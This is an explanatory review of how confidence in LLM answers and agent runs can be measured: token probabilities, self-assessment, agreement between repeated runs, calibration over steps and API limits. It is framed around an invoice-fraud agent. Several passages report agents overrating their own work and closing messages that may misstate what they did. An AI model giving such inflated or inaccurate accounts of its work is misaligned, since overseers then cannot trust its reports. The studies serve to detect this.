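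The difference between the two numbers shows the effect of the reasoning. On three sets of questions outside maths, the smaller model's number rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but modest. A first reading of 0.90 would become about 0.95 after a typical right answer and 0.86 after a typical wrong one.

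Finlay and colleagues also swapped the targets, training the early number on the result of a single attempt and the late number on the average over attempts. On the three sets outside maths, the swap increased the late number's calibration error in both models, in one case from 0.025 to 0.143. On the maths problems, it made almost no difference in the smaller model. This supports their view that the two numbers estimate different things, at least when the questions differ from those used in training.

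The invoice agent's developer can check the model without an investigator by comparing the average fraud probability it gives before and after reasoning. The share of suppliers who committed fraud doesn't depend on how long the model thinks, so reasoning should raise the probability for some suppliers and lower it for others, but leave the average over many suppliers about the same. If the average goes from 0.20 to 0.35, at least one set of probabilities is wrong. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the probabilities are right, because a model that moves to 0.99 for some suppliers and 0.01 for others can keep the right average even if both numbers are too extreme.

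### Chain length as a signal

Another family of signals uses the probabilities of the tokens inside the chain instead of those of the answer. DeepConf, a published method of this kind, computes a confidence for every token:

cₜ = −(1/k) Σ ln pₜ⁽ʲ⁾

where the sum runs over the k most probable candidates at position t. The value is high when one candidate takes nearly all the probability, because the others then have very negative logarithms. DeepConf averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the chain by its lowest average, on the theory that one badly uncertain stretch can ruin an argument.

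Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this with a small reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The model generated 16 chains for each of 500 maths problems, 200 at competition level from MATH500 and 300 at school level from GSM8K. The AUROC here compares right and wrong chains for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect it.

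| Score for a chain | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's score after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring shorter chains did as well as the confidence score or better, and once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length explained, the rest was no better than chance. This is mostly because the lowest point of a drifting signal can fall but not rise as the signal gets longer. When chains grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, their confidence score on MATH500 fell by 0.74. After Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same chains, which keeps the values but removes the slow drift, the score fell by only 0.15.

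The experiment used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 127 of the problems had both right and wrong chains to compare. Still, the result gives reason not to treat the average confidence of a long chain as a measure of doubt about its conclusion. It fits Welch and colleagues' finding that longer chains go with lower confidence in the answer.

The length of a chain of thought could serve as a confidence signal, since a model tends to write more when it finds a problem hard. But length is not a probability, and would have to be converted to one using cases with known outcomes. Mallappa also compared chains for the same problem, while the fraud rule compares chains for different suppliers. The model will write a longer chain for a supplier with 400 invoices than for one with four, whether or not either is honest.

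### Where to take the reading

A developer can read the label probability before the model reasons, read a signal at the end of one chain of reasoning, or combine the results of several chains. The best choice depends on how much reasoning improves the answers. To take accuracy into account, Welch and colleagues report the share of all questions on which a user would accept a wrong answer, averaged over every possible threshold (lower is better). On MathVista and MMMU-Pro, agreement after prompted reasoning did better than the answer probability without reasoning in all eight combinations of model and question set, with 0.068 against 0.143 for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista. On OK-VQA and the pet breeds, the answer probability without reasoning did better in six of eight, with 0.056 against 0.100 for the same model on the pets. So reasoning is probably worth using despite its effect on the signal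 if the agent has to add up invoices or match dates to reach a verdict, but the probability before reasoning may be better if the agent can judge the file at a glance.

The early reading also takes by far the least compute, since the model generates only one token after the file. But it doesn't reflect anything the model would have found while reasoning, such as a run of invoices just below the approval limit.

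Reading confidence at the end of a single chain requires no extra computation when the agent is going to reason anyway. However, it is the worst of the three options for the label probability, because the model's own conclusion inflates the probability most at that point. A number stated there has better support, but mainly in models whose developers trained stated numbers for calibration. Masking the conclusion before reading the probability might reduce this inflation. Masking would be harder for a fraud verdict than for a one-word answer, because the chain can state its conclusion in many ways ("sham supplier", "no legitimate explanation"), and software that looks for exact matches would miss most of them.

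When a model reasons before answering, sampling several chains gives the best-supported confidence signal but takes the most computing. The reasoning-trained Qwen model wrote an average of 1,373 tokens of reasoning per MathVista question, so ten chains take nearly 14,000 tokens, compared with one or two tokens for a direct answer. Running the chains in parallel saves time but not computing. Mallappa found that stopping chains early when their confidence dropped did no better than sampling fewer chains with the same total computing.

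A company could take the early reading for every supplier and run ten chains only where it is high. If 50 of 1,000 suspicious payments had high readings, the company would run 500 chains instead of 10,000. But a fraud that only reasoning would reveal would get a low early reading, so the company would never run the ten chains on it.

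## Studies of agents on long tasks

The experiments described so far score one reply to one question, but the invoice agent may make forty tool calls before it forms a view of the supplier. It opens payment records, searches for delivery notes, writes to the purchasing manager and reads the reply. The trajectory of such a run is its full record, including every message, tool call and result.

Each signal is harder to compute on a trajectory than on a single answer. Token probabilities arrive separately for each step, so on a forty-step task the developer has to combine forty scores into one. Repeated runs no longer share the same evidence after the first step, because an agent that starts by opening the bank records learns different things than one that starts by writing to the manager, and every later step builds on that difference. When the developer asks for P(True) or a stated number,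 the model has to judge a long transcript that it wrote itself.

### Combining scores across steps

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested all of these signals on agents, using five models: gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. One set of 200 tasks, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), requires the right series of tool calls over several turns. Three more sets come from τ²-bench, where the agent looks up and changes records for a simulated customer of a shop (114 tasks), an airline (50) or a phone company (114). Each model ran each task once at temperature zero, and the benchmark marked that run as a success or a failure. The researchers measured agreement by running each task three more times with the same model at temperature 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one.

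For the token signals, they scored only the tokens of each tool call or message and left out the reasoning before it, although that reasoning can still inflate the scores. They then combined the step scores in four ways: taking the first, the last, the mean or the minimum. If the invoice agent takes four actions with scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.99, these rules give 0.90, 0.99, 0.86 and 0.60, so a threshold of 0.95 lets the run through only under the last-step rule. The minimum makes sense if one bad step ruins a run, and the last step makes sense if problems appear at the end.

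The table gives the AUROC on the phone-company tasks for one token score, the product of the token probabilities in each action.

| Model | First | Mean | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

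With the same runs and token probabilities from Qwen3.5-9B, the mean gives an AUROC of 0.725, the best token result on any of the τ²-bench sets, while the first step gives 0.228, far worse than chance. No rule works for all five models, and a rule that works for a model on one set can fail for the same model on another. With gpt-4o-mini and a length-normalized score, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the phone-company tasks, where discarding the least confident runs would have left a worse selection than discarding runs at random.

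AUROC was below 0.5 for 91 of the 240 combinations of three token scores, four rules, five models and four sets of tasks. Many of these are probably noise, since only 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5. But 21 is still far more than chance would produce, and 15 of them were on the phone-company tasks. One possible cause is repetition. An agent that keeps sending the same useless request can copy its own earlier text, which makes its tokens very probable even though the run is making no progress.

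Multiplying the steps' confidences might seem more principled than averaging them. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show why it fails even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two steps succeed or fail together on the toss of a fair coin. Each has a 50% chance of success, so the product is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead succeeds only when the first fails, the product is still 25% and the run never succeeds. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

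p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The earlier figure of 36% for getting all twenty judgements right, when each is 95% likely to be right, assumed that errors were independent. The true figure could be anything from 0% to 95%, depending on how the errors overlap.

In practice, successes seem to cluster. Lin and colleagues found that steps in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, were more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had. For both models tested, multiplying the average success rates therefore underestimated the chance that every step would succeed. If a developer instead multiplies the numbers an agent reports, and those are too high, this second error may partly offset the first. Multiplying also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, which isn't true if the agent notices a failed search and tries again.

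### Learning the combination from past runs

A developer can fit a rule to past runs with known outcomes instead of choosing one in advance. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) turn the token logprobs of a whole run into 48 numbers, such as how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the number of steps. A logistic regression converts these into one probability of success. The table compares three simpler signals with a version of this method that uses only the most useful of the 48 numbers. The comparison covers obscure facts (SimpleQA), hard science questions (GPQA) and very hard exam questions (HLE).

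| Signal | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token score, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Token score, all steps averaged | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.414 | 0.649 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| Fitted combination | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

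On HLE, the regression had a calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.656 for a stated number. Its AUROC was 0.644, compared with 0.614, so it was only slightly better at telling successful runs from failed ones. The regression mainly lowered every score to match how rarely agents succeed on these questions.

A test on new tasks supports this reading. Zhang, Xiong and Wu fitted the regression on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and applied it to HLE. It ranked answers as well as a regression fitted on HLE itself, with an AUROC of 0.645 in both cases, but its calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. Calibration carried over better between similar tasks. A regression fitted on SimpleQA had an error of only 0.070 on HotpotQA, where answers also depend on looking things up. A regression fitted on seven pooled sets of questions had an error of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general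 assistants, which was lower than the 0.142 from fitting on GAIA directly.

A company could fit such a model to its own agent's past investigations. The tests on SimpleQA used only 100 to 400 runs with known outcomes, and with so few runs the simple regression did better than larger neural networks. But the company would have to use runs from its own kind of work, since the level of the score may not carry over from other tasks.

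### Agreement between whole runs

Two runs of an agent almost never match word for word, so measuring agreement requires defining what counts as the same. Bouchard and Chauhan tried six definitions, and two of them did best most often.

Action-set agreement lists the kinds of action in each run, ignoring order and repeats. It then divides the number of kinds that two runs share by the number that appear in either, and averages this over the repeated runs:

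A = (1/m) Σⱼ |S ∩ Sⱼ| / |S ∪ Sⱼ|

where S is the set of actions in the original run, Sⱼ the set in the jth repeat and m the number of repeats, here three. Suppose the invoice agent first searches the payments, searches the delivery notes and freezes the supplier's account. In a repeat, it makes both searches but emails the manager instead of freezing the account. The two runs share two of four kinds of action, which gives 0.5. Software can compute this from the logs without another model. But the measure ignores what the agent passes to each tool, so two runs that freeze the accounts of different suppliers agree perfectly.

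Judged equivalence is the share of repeats that another model, here a small Gemini model, judges to have reached the same outcome as the original run. The judge reads both transcripts and decides whether they end with the same changes to the records and the same answer, even if the steps differed. It doesn't assess whether either run is correct. For 1,365 pairs of runs, the database showed definitively whether the outcomes matched. In this set, 88% of the pairs that the judge called equivalent were equivalent, and the judge identified 93% of all equivalent pairs. A larger Gemini model agreed with the judge on 91% of the airline pairs.

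Agreement on the first action performed close to chance as a confidence signal on the τ²-bench tasks, because nearly every run opened with a message to the customer. Comparing only the closing messages did better in some cases but had the lowest average of any family of signals. A closing message is the agent's account of what it did, which may not match the records.

Like the other signals, comparing whole runs can miss mistakes that the runs share. Over all τ²-bench tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs in which only one succeeded and 40% of pairs in which both failed. Because many runs failed, these rates imply that about 36% of the pairs judged equivalent were pairs of failures. With gpt-4o-mini on the phone-company tasks, where only 11% of runs succeeded, judged equivalence had an AUROC of 0.342, which means that runs that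 agreed were more likely to be wrong than runs that didn't.

With only three repeats, all of them must match to meet a threshold of 0.95. By the calculation used earlier for single answers, three matches show only that the long-run match rate is probably above 0.37. More repeats would help. Across the τ²-bench sets, the average AUROC of judged equivalence rose from 0.63 with one repeat to 0.68 with three, and several of the curves were still rising.

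Repeating a run is also harder for a company than for a benchmark, which gives each run a fresh copy of the database and a new simulated customer. Once the invoice agent has emailed the purchasing manager, the manager already knows about the first investigation when a second one starts. To repeat runs, the company would need a copy of the records and an agent that can only read them.

### Which signal ranked runs best

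Bouchard and Chauhan compared kinds of signal by taking each kind's best AUROC for every combination of model and task set and averaging these values.

| Kind of signal | Average of the best AUROCs | Versions to choose from | Extra runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.628 | 12 | 0 |
| Self-assessment (P(True) or stated number) | 0.691 | 2 | 0 |
| Action agreement | 0.705 | 4 | 3 |
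| Agreement of closing messages | 0.603 | 1 | 3 |
| Judged equivalence | 0.686 | 1 | 3 |

Choosing the best version after seeing the results favours kinds of signal with more versions. Token probabilities had twelve versions for each combination and still came fourth. Judged equivalence had only one, so its 0.686 is arguably more impressive than the 0.705 for action agreement. A developer has to choose one version in advance, and on the fifteen τ²-bench combinations the best fixed rule for a token score averaged only 0.53.

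Bouchard and Chauhan also ranked runs by their number of turns, shortest first, although turn count is not itself a confidence signal. Across the same fifteen combinations, their published figures average 0.66 for turn count, 0.59 for P(True) and 0.68 for judged equivalence. Turn count did almost as well as judged equivalence, which needs three extra runs and a judge. This is partly because the benchmark automatically fails any run that hits the step limit. Turn count is also unavailable until the run ends. Still, a confidence signal that does no better than turn count may mostly reflect how long the agent struggled.

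Self-assessment was much less consistent than its average suggests. On BFCL, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for every model, but on the airline tasks it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 succeeded equally often on the airline tasks, yet their AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66, so a model's success rate does not show whether it can judge its own work.

Most of these differences are uncertain. The typical 95% interval extends 0.10 on either side of the AUROC, or 0.17 where there were fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On the airline tasks, the best form of agreement beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the interval for the difference excluded zero only for Qwen3.5-9B.

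None of the signals was close to being calibrated well enough for a threshold of 0.95. Across all twenty combinations, the published calibration errors average 0.23 for judged equivalence, 0.31 for P(True), 0.32 for stated numbers and 0.51 for the averaged token score.

All of these scores describe completed runs, but the invoice agent has to decide whether to report the supplier partway through its work. Bouchard and Chauhan ran a small test closer to that situation. At 647 points where gpt-4o-mini had chosen an action in the airline tasks, they kept the transcript so far fixed and had the model choose again five times without carrying out the action. Frequent changes in the chosen action might mean that the run is going wrong, but the AUROC was at most 0.588. They suggest that full runs carry more information because they include the consequences of each action. That is plausible, but this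 test can't establish it, because it had only 50 tasks and 12 successes, and the best full-run signal for the same model and tasks had an AUROC of 0.647, with an interval that also included chance.

### Asking an agent whether it will succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked stronger models for stated probabilities on longer tasks. They drew 100 software problems from SWE-bench Pro, where solutions change about 107 lines across four files on average and tests determine whether the fix works. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and separate copies of the same model estimated at different points the chance of success.

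Before the attempt, the estimating copy could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it saw the trajectory after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished fix. In another version of the final review, the researchers told the model to look for bugs before giving a number. The table shows the average estimates.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
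|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

After an ordinary review, the models' estimated success rates were two to three and a half times their actual rates. Estimates at the top of the scale, which the fraud rule depends on, were no more reliable. When Gemini 3 Pro gave a probability near 100%, only about 20% of the fixes worked. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful ones were below 0.3.

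These models date from late 2025. Newer ones may solve more of the tasks, which would shrink the gap even if they were no better at predicting which attempts will fail.

The estimates were also weak at ranking attempts. Before the attempt, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. After an ordinary review, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, even though the reviewer could see the finished fix. The intervals are wide (0.49 to 0.78 for Claude's early estimate), so no single difference is reliable, but AUROC fell after review in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix reassures the reviewer. In one case, the early estimate was 45% on the grounds that the fix would require guessing the name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy-looking fix, the reviewer gave 82%, but the fix failed. The same could happen with fraud, where an agent's well-written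 report may make the case look stronger than the records do.

Confidence usually fell during the attempt, but the drop did not help identify failures. It occurred in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, and average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five percentage points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A company that stopped its agent whenever confidence dropped would therefore stop good and bad investigations about equally often.

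The table also shows that the estimate depends heavily on which copy of the model is asked and what it sees. After three quarters of its steps, Claude's average estimate was 17%, which was too low. After the attempt, a copy that saw the fix instead of the unfinished work gave 61%, which was far too high.

GPT and Gemini were both overconfident about each other's fixes as well as their own. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own fixes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own, so a preference for their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. Asking models from several companies doesn't solve the problem. Before the attempt, all three models agreed on whether it would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

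### Looking for flaws and rescaling

The instruction to look for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one example, a fix added a missing field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the fix an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would drop the field again and gave the fix a 25% chance, and it did fail.

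Lower estimates are automatically better calibrated when most attempts fail, so the instruction helps separate failures from successes only if it lowers the estimates for failures more. GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount for both, 11 points for successful attempts and 12 for failed ones, and its AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55. Claude's fell by 8 points for successes and 16 for failures, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini showed a pattern similar to Claude's. Kaddour and colleagues interpret this as a real improvement for Claude and Gemini, though the difference is not statistically significant for either model.

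For GPT, Platt scaling, a purely statistical correction, did much better. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated numbers into observed success rates, and it reduced the calibration error of the ordinary review to 0.01. But the curve keeps the order of the estimates, so it can't improve an AUROC of 0.58. When scores barely separate success from failure, a good correction moves nearly all of them close to the average success rate, here 35%. Hardly any would then reach the 0.95 needed to permit an action.

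Still, the instruction to look for flaws is easy to adapt. A second copy of the invoice agent's model could look for innocent explanations, such as software licences that never produce delivery notes, before it gives a probability. This would lower the probability for every supplier if the effect is like the one for GPT, or lower it more for the innocent ones if the effect is like the one for Claude. A company would have to test which happens with its own model.

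### Calibration at each step

A signal can look well calibrated over a whole run because errors at the start and the end cancel out. Lin and colleagues found such a case when they had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 HotpotQA questions by searching a small collection of articles, with at most six steps per question. At each step, the model stated the probability that its final answer would be right, which gave 954 probabilities to compare with the outcomes.

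With all steps pooled, the calibration error was 0.125. At the first step, the model's average estimate was about 49%, and 66% of runs went on to succeed, so the estimate was 16.6 points too low. The gap then moved steadily in the other direction. By the sixth step, the average estimate was about 45%, but only 13% of the remaining runs succeeded, so it was 32.0 points too high. The model's confidence had hardly changed, although the runs still going were mostly ones that had got stuck. Only 15 runs lasted that long, so the final figure is rough, but the overall shift was clear however the researchers resampled the runs.

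Correcting all the steps with one curve reduced the pooled error to 0.028 but left an error of 0.260 at the worst step with at least 30 runs. A simple formula that used only the step number had a pooled error of 0.046, less than half that of the model's stated estimate, although it was slightly worse at ranking (AUROC 0.562 against 0.591). A developer who sets a threshold on an agent's running estimate should therefore check calibration separately for early and late steps. Otherwise, the estimates could be most inflated in long, difficult investigations, where a false report may be most likely.

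This drift is the opposite of the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues saw in coding agents. The studies differ in several ways, including the models, the tasks and who gave the estimate, so there is no reason to expect one correction for time to work for every agent.

### Whether the evidence settles the answer

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signal called P(Sufficient) for conversations in which evidence arrives bit by bit. The model is asked whether the information so far is enough to establish that an answer is the only correct one, and P(Sufficient) is the probability it gives to the option that means yes. P(True), by contrast, is based on asking whether the answer is correct. If the clues are that a city is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, a model may correctly guess Bogor, but P(Sufficient)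 should stay low because other cities also fit.

They tested it with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Two sets of dialogues were guessing games, one about objects and one about cities, and two were quiz questions with clues that get steadily easier. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B was right 18.6% of the time. The table shows the same model's average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, at each stage of the dialogue.

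| Signal | Object game | City game | GRACE quiz | TrickMe quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 59.6 | 65.5 | 39.1 | 47.5 |
| Agreement of repeated answers | 33.0 | 56.9 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| P(True) | 67.8 | 80.0 | 37.0 | 35.6 |
| P(Sufficient) | 13.1 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 23.2 |

P(Sufficient) worked best with this model. With Qwen2.5 72B, its gap in the object game was 45.9 points, larger than the 42.1 for P(True). The measure is also lenient because, like ECE, it gives a perfect score to a signal that always reports the average accuracy, in this case the average at each stage.

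The researchers also tested whether confidence responds to evidence or just to more conversation. They replaced a useful clue with an empty exchange, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering "Yes". In the city game, P(Sufficient) for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.3% to 27.6% after a real clue but fell to 3.0% after an empty exchange. P(True) did worse, rising for the smaller Llama model from 73.6% to 83.3% after a real clue and to 85.4% after an empty exchange. P(Sufficient) wasn't reliable for every model, though. For Qwen2.5 72B, it fell by about 12 points after the empty exchange and by 13 after the real clue.

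This test adds one short exchange, so it varies the number of turns but not the length of the context. It doesn't show what happens to a signal when the invoice agent has read 50,000 tokens of bank statements. Zhang, Yang and colleagues came a little closer in a second test, which replaced the dialogue with a short summary of the same clues. Accuracy hardly changed, but P(Sufficient) in the object game dropped from 63.1% to 13.2% for the smaller Qwen model and from 34.8% to 15.3% for the larger Llama. The summary changed the format as well as the length, so the cause is unclear. Either way, an agent that condenses its notes partway through an investigation could move above or below a threshold without learning anything new.

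For the fraud case, P(Sufficient) is a useful check for thin evidence, and could help separate a supplier with a few odd payments from one whose records leave no innocent explanation. But it isn't the probability of fraud. Fraud can be 97% likely while an innocent explanation remains possible, and a model that answers the question literally should then say that the evidence is not sufficient. The guessing games also include only dialogues in which the answer eventually became certain, and in many real investigations it never does.

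### What tools do to confidence

Agents usually get their evidence from tools, and the kind of tool may affect how far to trust an agent's confidence. According to Bouchard and Chauhan, *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan et al., 2026) found that evidence-gathering tools make agents overconfident, while verification tools can reduce miscalibration. For the invoice agent, a search that returns ten suspicious payments would be an evidence-gathering tool, and a program that recalculates the totals would be a verification tool.

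If this holds for accounting, it is a problem because the agent spends most of its work gathering evidence. A search for missing delivery notes can return a long list for an honest software supplier, and each item makes the transcript look more like a fraud case. A developer could test for this by adding records that are irrelevant to guilt, like the empty exchanges in the guessing games, and checking whether the agent's estimate of the probability of fraud rises.

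### Success at a task and the truth of a suspicion

Nearly all of these studies test how well a signal predicts that the agent completed its task or gave the right final answer, which is different from the probability of fraud. A perfect signal of task success would be close to 1 whether the agent correctly found fraud or correctly cleared the supplier, so the company can't compare it with the reporting threshold.

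Changing the question fixes this for some signals. The developer can show the model the full transcript and ask for the probability that the payments are fraudulent, instead of the probability that the investigation succeeded. To measure agreement, the software can run several separate investigations and count how many conclude there was fraud. This doesn't work for action-set agreement, because two runs can open the same records with the same tools and reach opposite conclusions. Judged equivalence could work if the judge compared only the conclusions about the supplier.

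But the results above may not carry over to the new question. Agents may be better or worse at judging a claim about someone else than at judging their own work. Labels are also harder to get. A benchmark can check a database or run a test within seconds, but the company may wait months for an investigator's finding and will never get one for suppliers that nobody investigates.

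## Which signals today's models and interfaces make available

Most of the token-probability results above come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that deploys an invoice agent is more likely to rent a stronger model from a provider and use it through an API, which lets software send prompts and receive replies. The company can then use only the signals that the API returns, which for the strongest models of late 2026 usually include only text.

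### OpenAI

Developers can request logprobs or set the temperature in GPT-6 models only when the reasoning effort setting is "none", according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* (as of October 2026). GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so a company that uses either can't get token probabilities or set the temperature.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* already set the same condition for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Older GPT-5 models reject any request that includes these settings. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one team describes losing the confidence score for its answers when it moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini.

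Neither guide explains the restriction. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes an error message that says only that reasoning models don't support logprobs. Another user suspects, without offering evidence, that OpenAI wants to hide information about special tokens.

Even with reasoning off, users have had trouble getting more than the probability of the token the model wrote. One user in the same thread found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidate tokens per position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but an error from its smaller version. The errors look like faults rather than policy, since the interface has a separate message for requests it forbids.

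Another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that logprobs for classification labels disappeared with structured output, a mode that forces the reply into a fixed, machine-readable format. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list, while GPT-4.1 returned the logprobs. A developer would need to check whether GPT-6 Sol and Luna have the same gaps.

### Anthropic

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* (as of November 2026), this compatibility layer ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that field of the reply empty.

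Developers have less control over sampling than they used to. In September 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* still allowed any temperature from 0 to 1. Claude 4.7 and later models now reject values below 1, and the compatibility layer lowers higher values to 1, leaving 1 as the only usable temperature. Each request returns one reply, so ten samples take ten requests.

Anthropic's *Migration guide* also notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. A company that may have to justify a report later should store each reading when it takes it, because rerunning the prompt may not reproduce the number.

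Developers can still estimate Claude's label probability by repeated sampling. Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, but the guide describes how to turn reasoning off at all but the two highest effort levels. As explained earlier, agreement among direct answers at temperature 1 converges on the label probability. A developer could therefore send the supplier's file 59 times and ask for a one-word answer each time. If all 59 replies are "yes", the label probability is probably at least 0.95. This method doesn't work with GPT-6 Astra, which can't answer without reasoning.

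### Google

In July 2025, Google introduced log probabilities (logprobs) for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, explains how to get the logprob of each chosen token and of the top 1 to 20 candidates, including when answers are restricted to a fixed list. In Dong's example, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The logprob of "Neutral" is −0.0214, a probability of 0.979, while "Positive" has a probability of 0.008 and "Negative" 0.004. Dong suggests accepting an answer only above a level such as 90%, but doesn't test how often answers above that level are right.

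Access has been erratic since then. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* report that the feature stopped working on Gemini 2.5 around 24 October, apparently in 2025, without an announcement. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user reports that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 worked until the service replied that the model didn't support logprobs.

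In the 2026 forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that logprobs still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models, and asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was "WAI" (working as intended). It said that 3.X models no longer return logprobs but gave no reason, and it is a forum reply rather than published policy. As of December 2025, Google's *Content generation parameters* still described the feature, with a general warning that the available settings may differ between models.

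Google is also removing control over sampling. techdevnotes (2026), a site that tracks changes to developer documentation, reports that Google deprecated temperature and two related settings on 21 July 2026. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores custom values for these settings. This is riskier than returning an error, as Anthropic does, because a developer who requests a temperature of 0.7 may not notice that the samples came from the default setting.

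### Open-weight models

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can compute every signal, and ordinary server software already returns most of the data required. *Add scores output from TGI*, a discussion of Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference server, explains how to request logprobs for the output tokens and for the top candidates at each position. With an extra setting at launch, the server also returns logprobs for the prompt tokens.

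Prompt logprobs let a developer score text that the model did not write. To compare "fraud" with the two-token verdict "no fraud", the software can append each verdict to the file and read its probability. It can also read the probabilities of the units digits that could follow a tens digit of 8 or 7, and so calculate the exact average of a stated number. A developer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company may not get prompt logprobs, because the host decides which fields its interface returns.

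### What partial access does to each signal

Suppose the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.90, and the interface returns nothing about the other tokens. The remaining 0.10 could belong to "No", or to lower-case "yes" and openings such as "The". The normalized label probability could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1, so the developer can't tell whether it reaches a threshold of 0.95. The developer can be sure only if "Yes" alone has at least 0.95, because normalizing can't lower it. P(True) has the same problem. If "True" has 0.66 and the interface doesn't return the probability of "False", P(True) could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.

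Digit weighting is affected more because it uses the probabilities of digits the model didn't write. When the model wrote "95" in the earlier example, the tens digit 9 had a probability of 0.7, and the tens contributed 86 points to the weighted average. If the interface reports only the probability of the 9, that contribution could be anything from 63 to 87 points.

Losing logprobs under structured output is easier to work around. The agent can write its findings in the fixed format, and the software can then ask for a one-word verdict in a separate plain-text request. The developer has to set the threshold for that second prompt.

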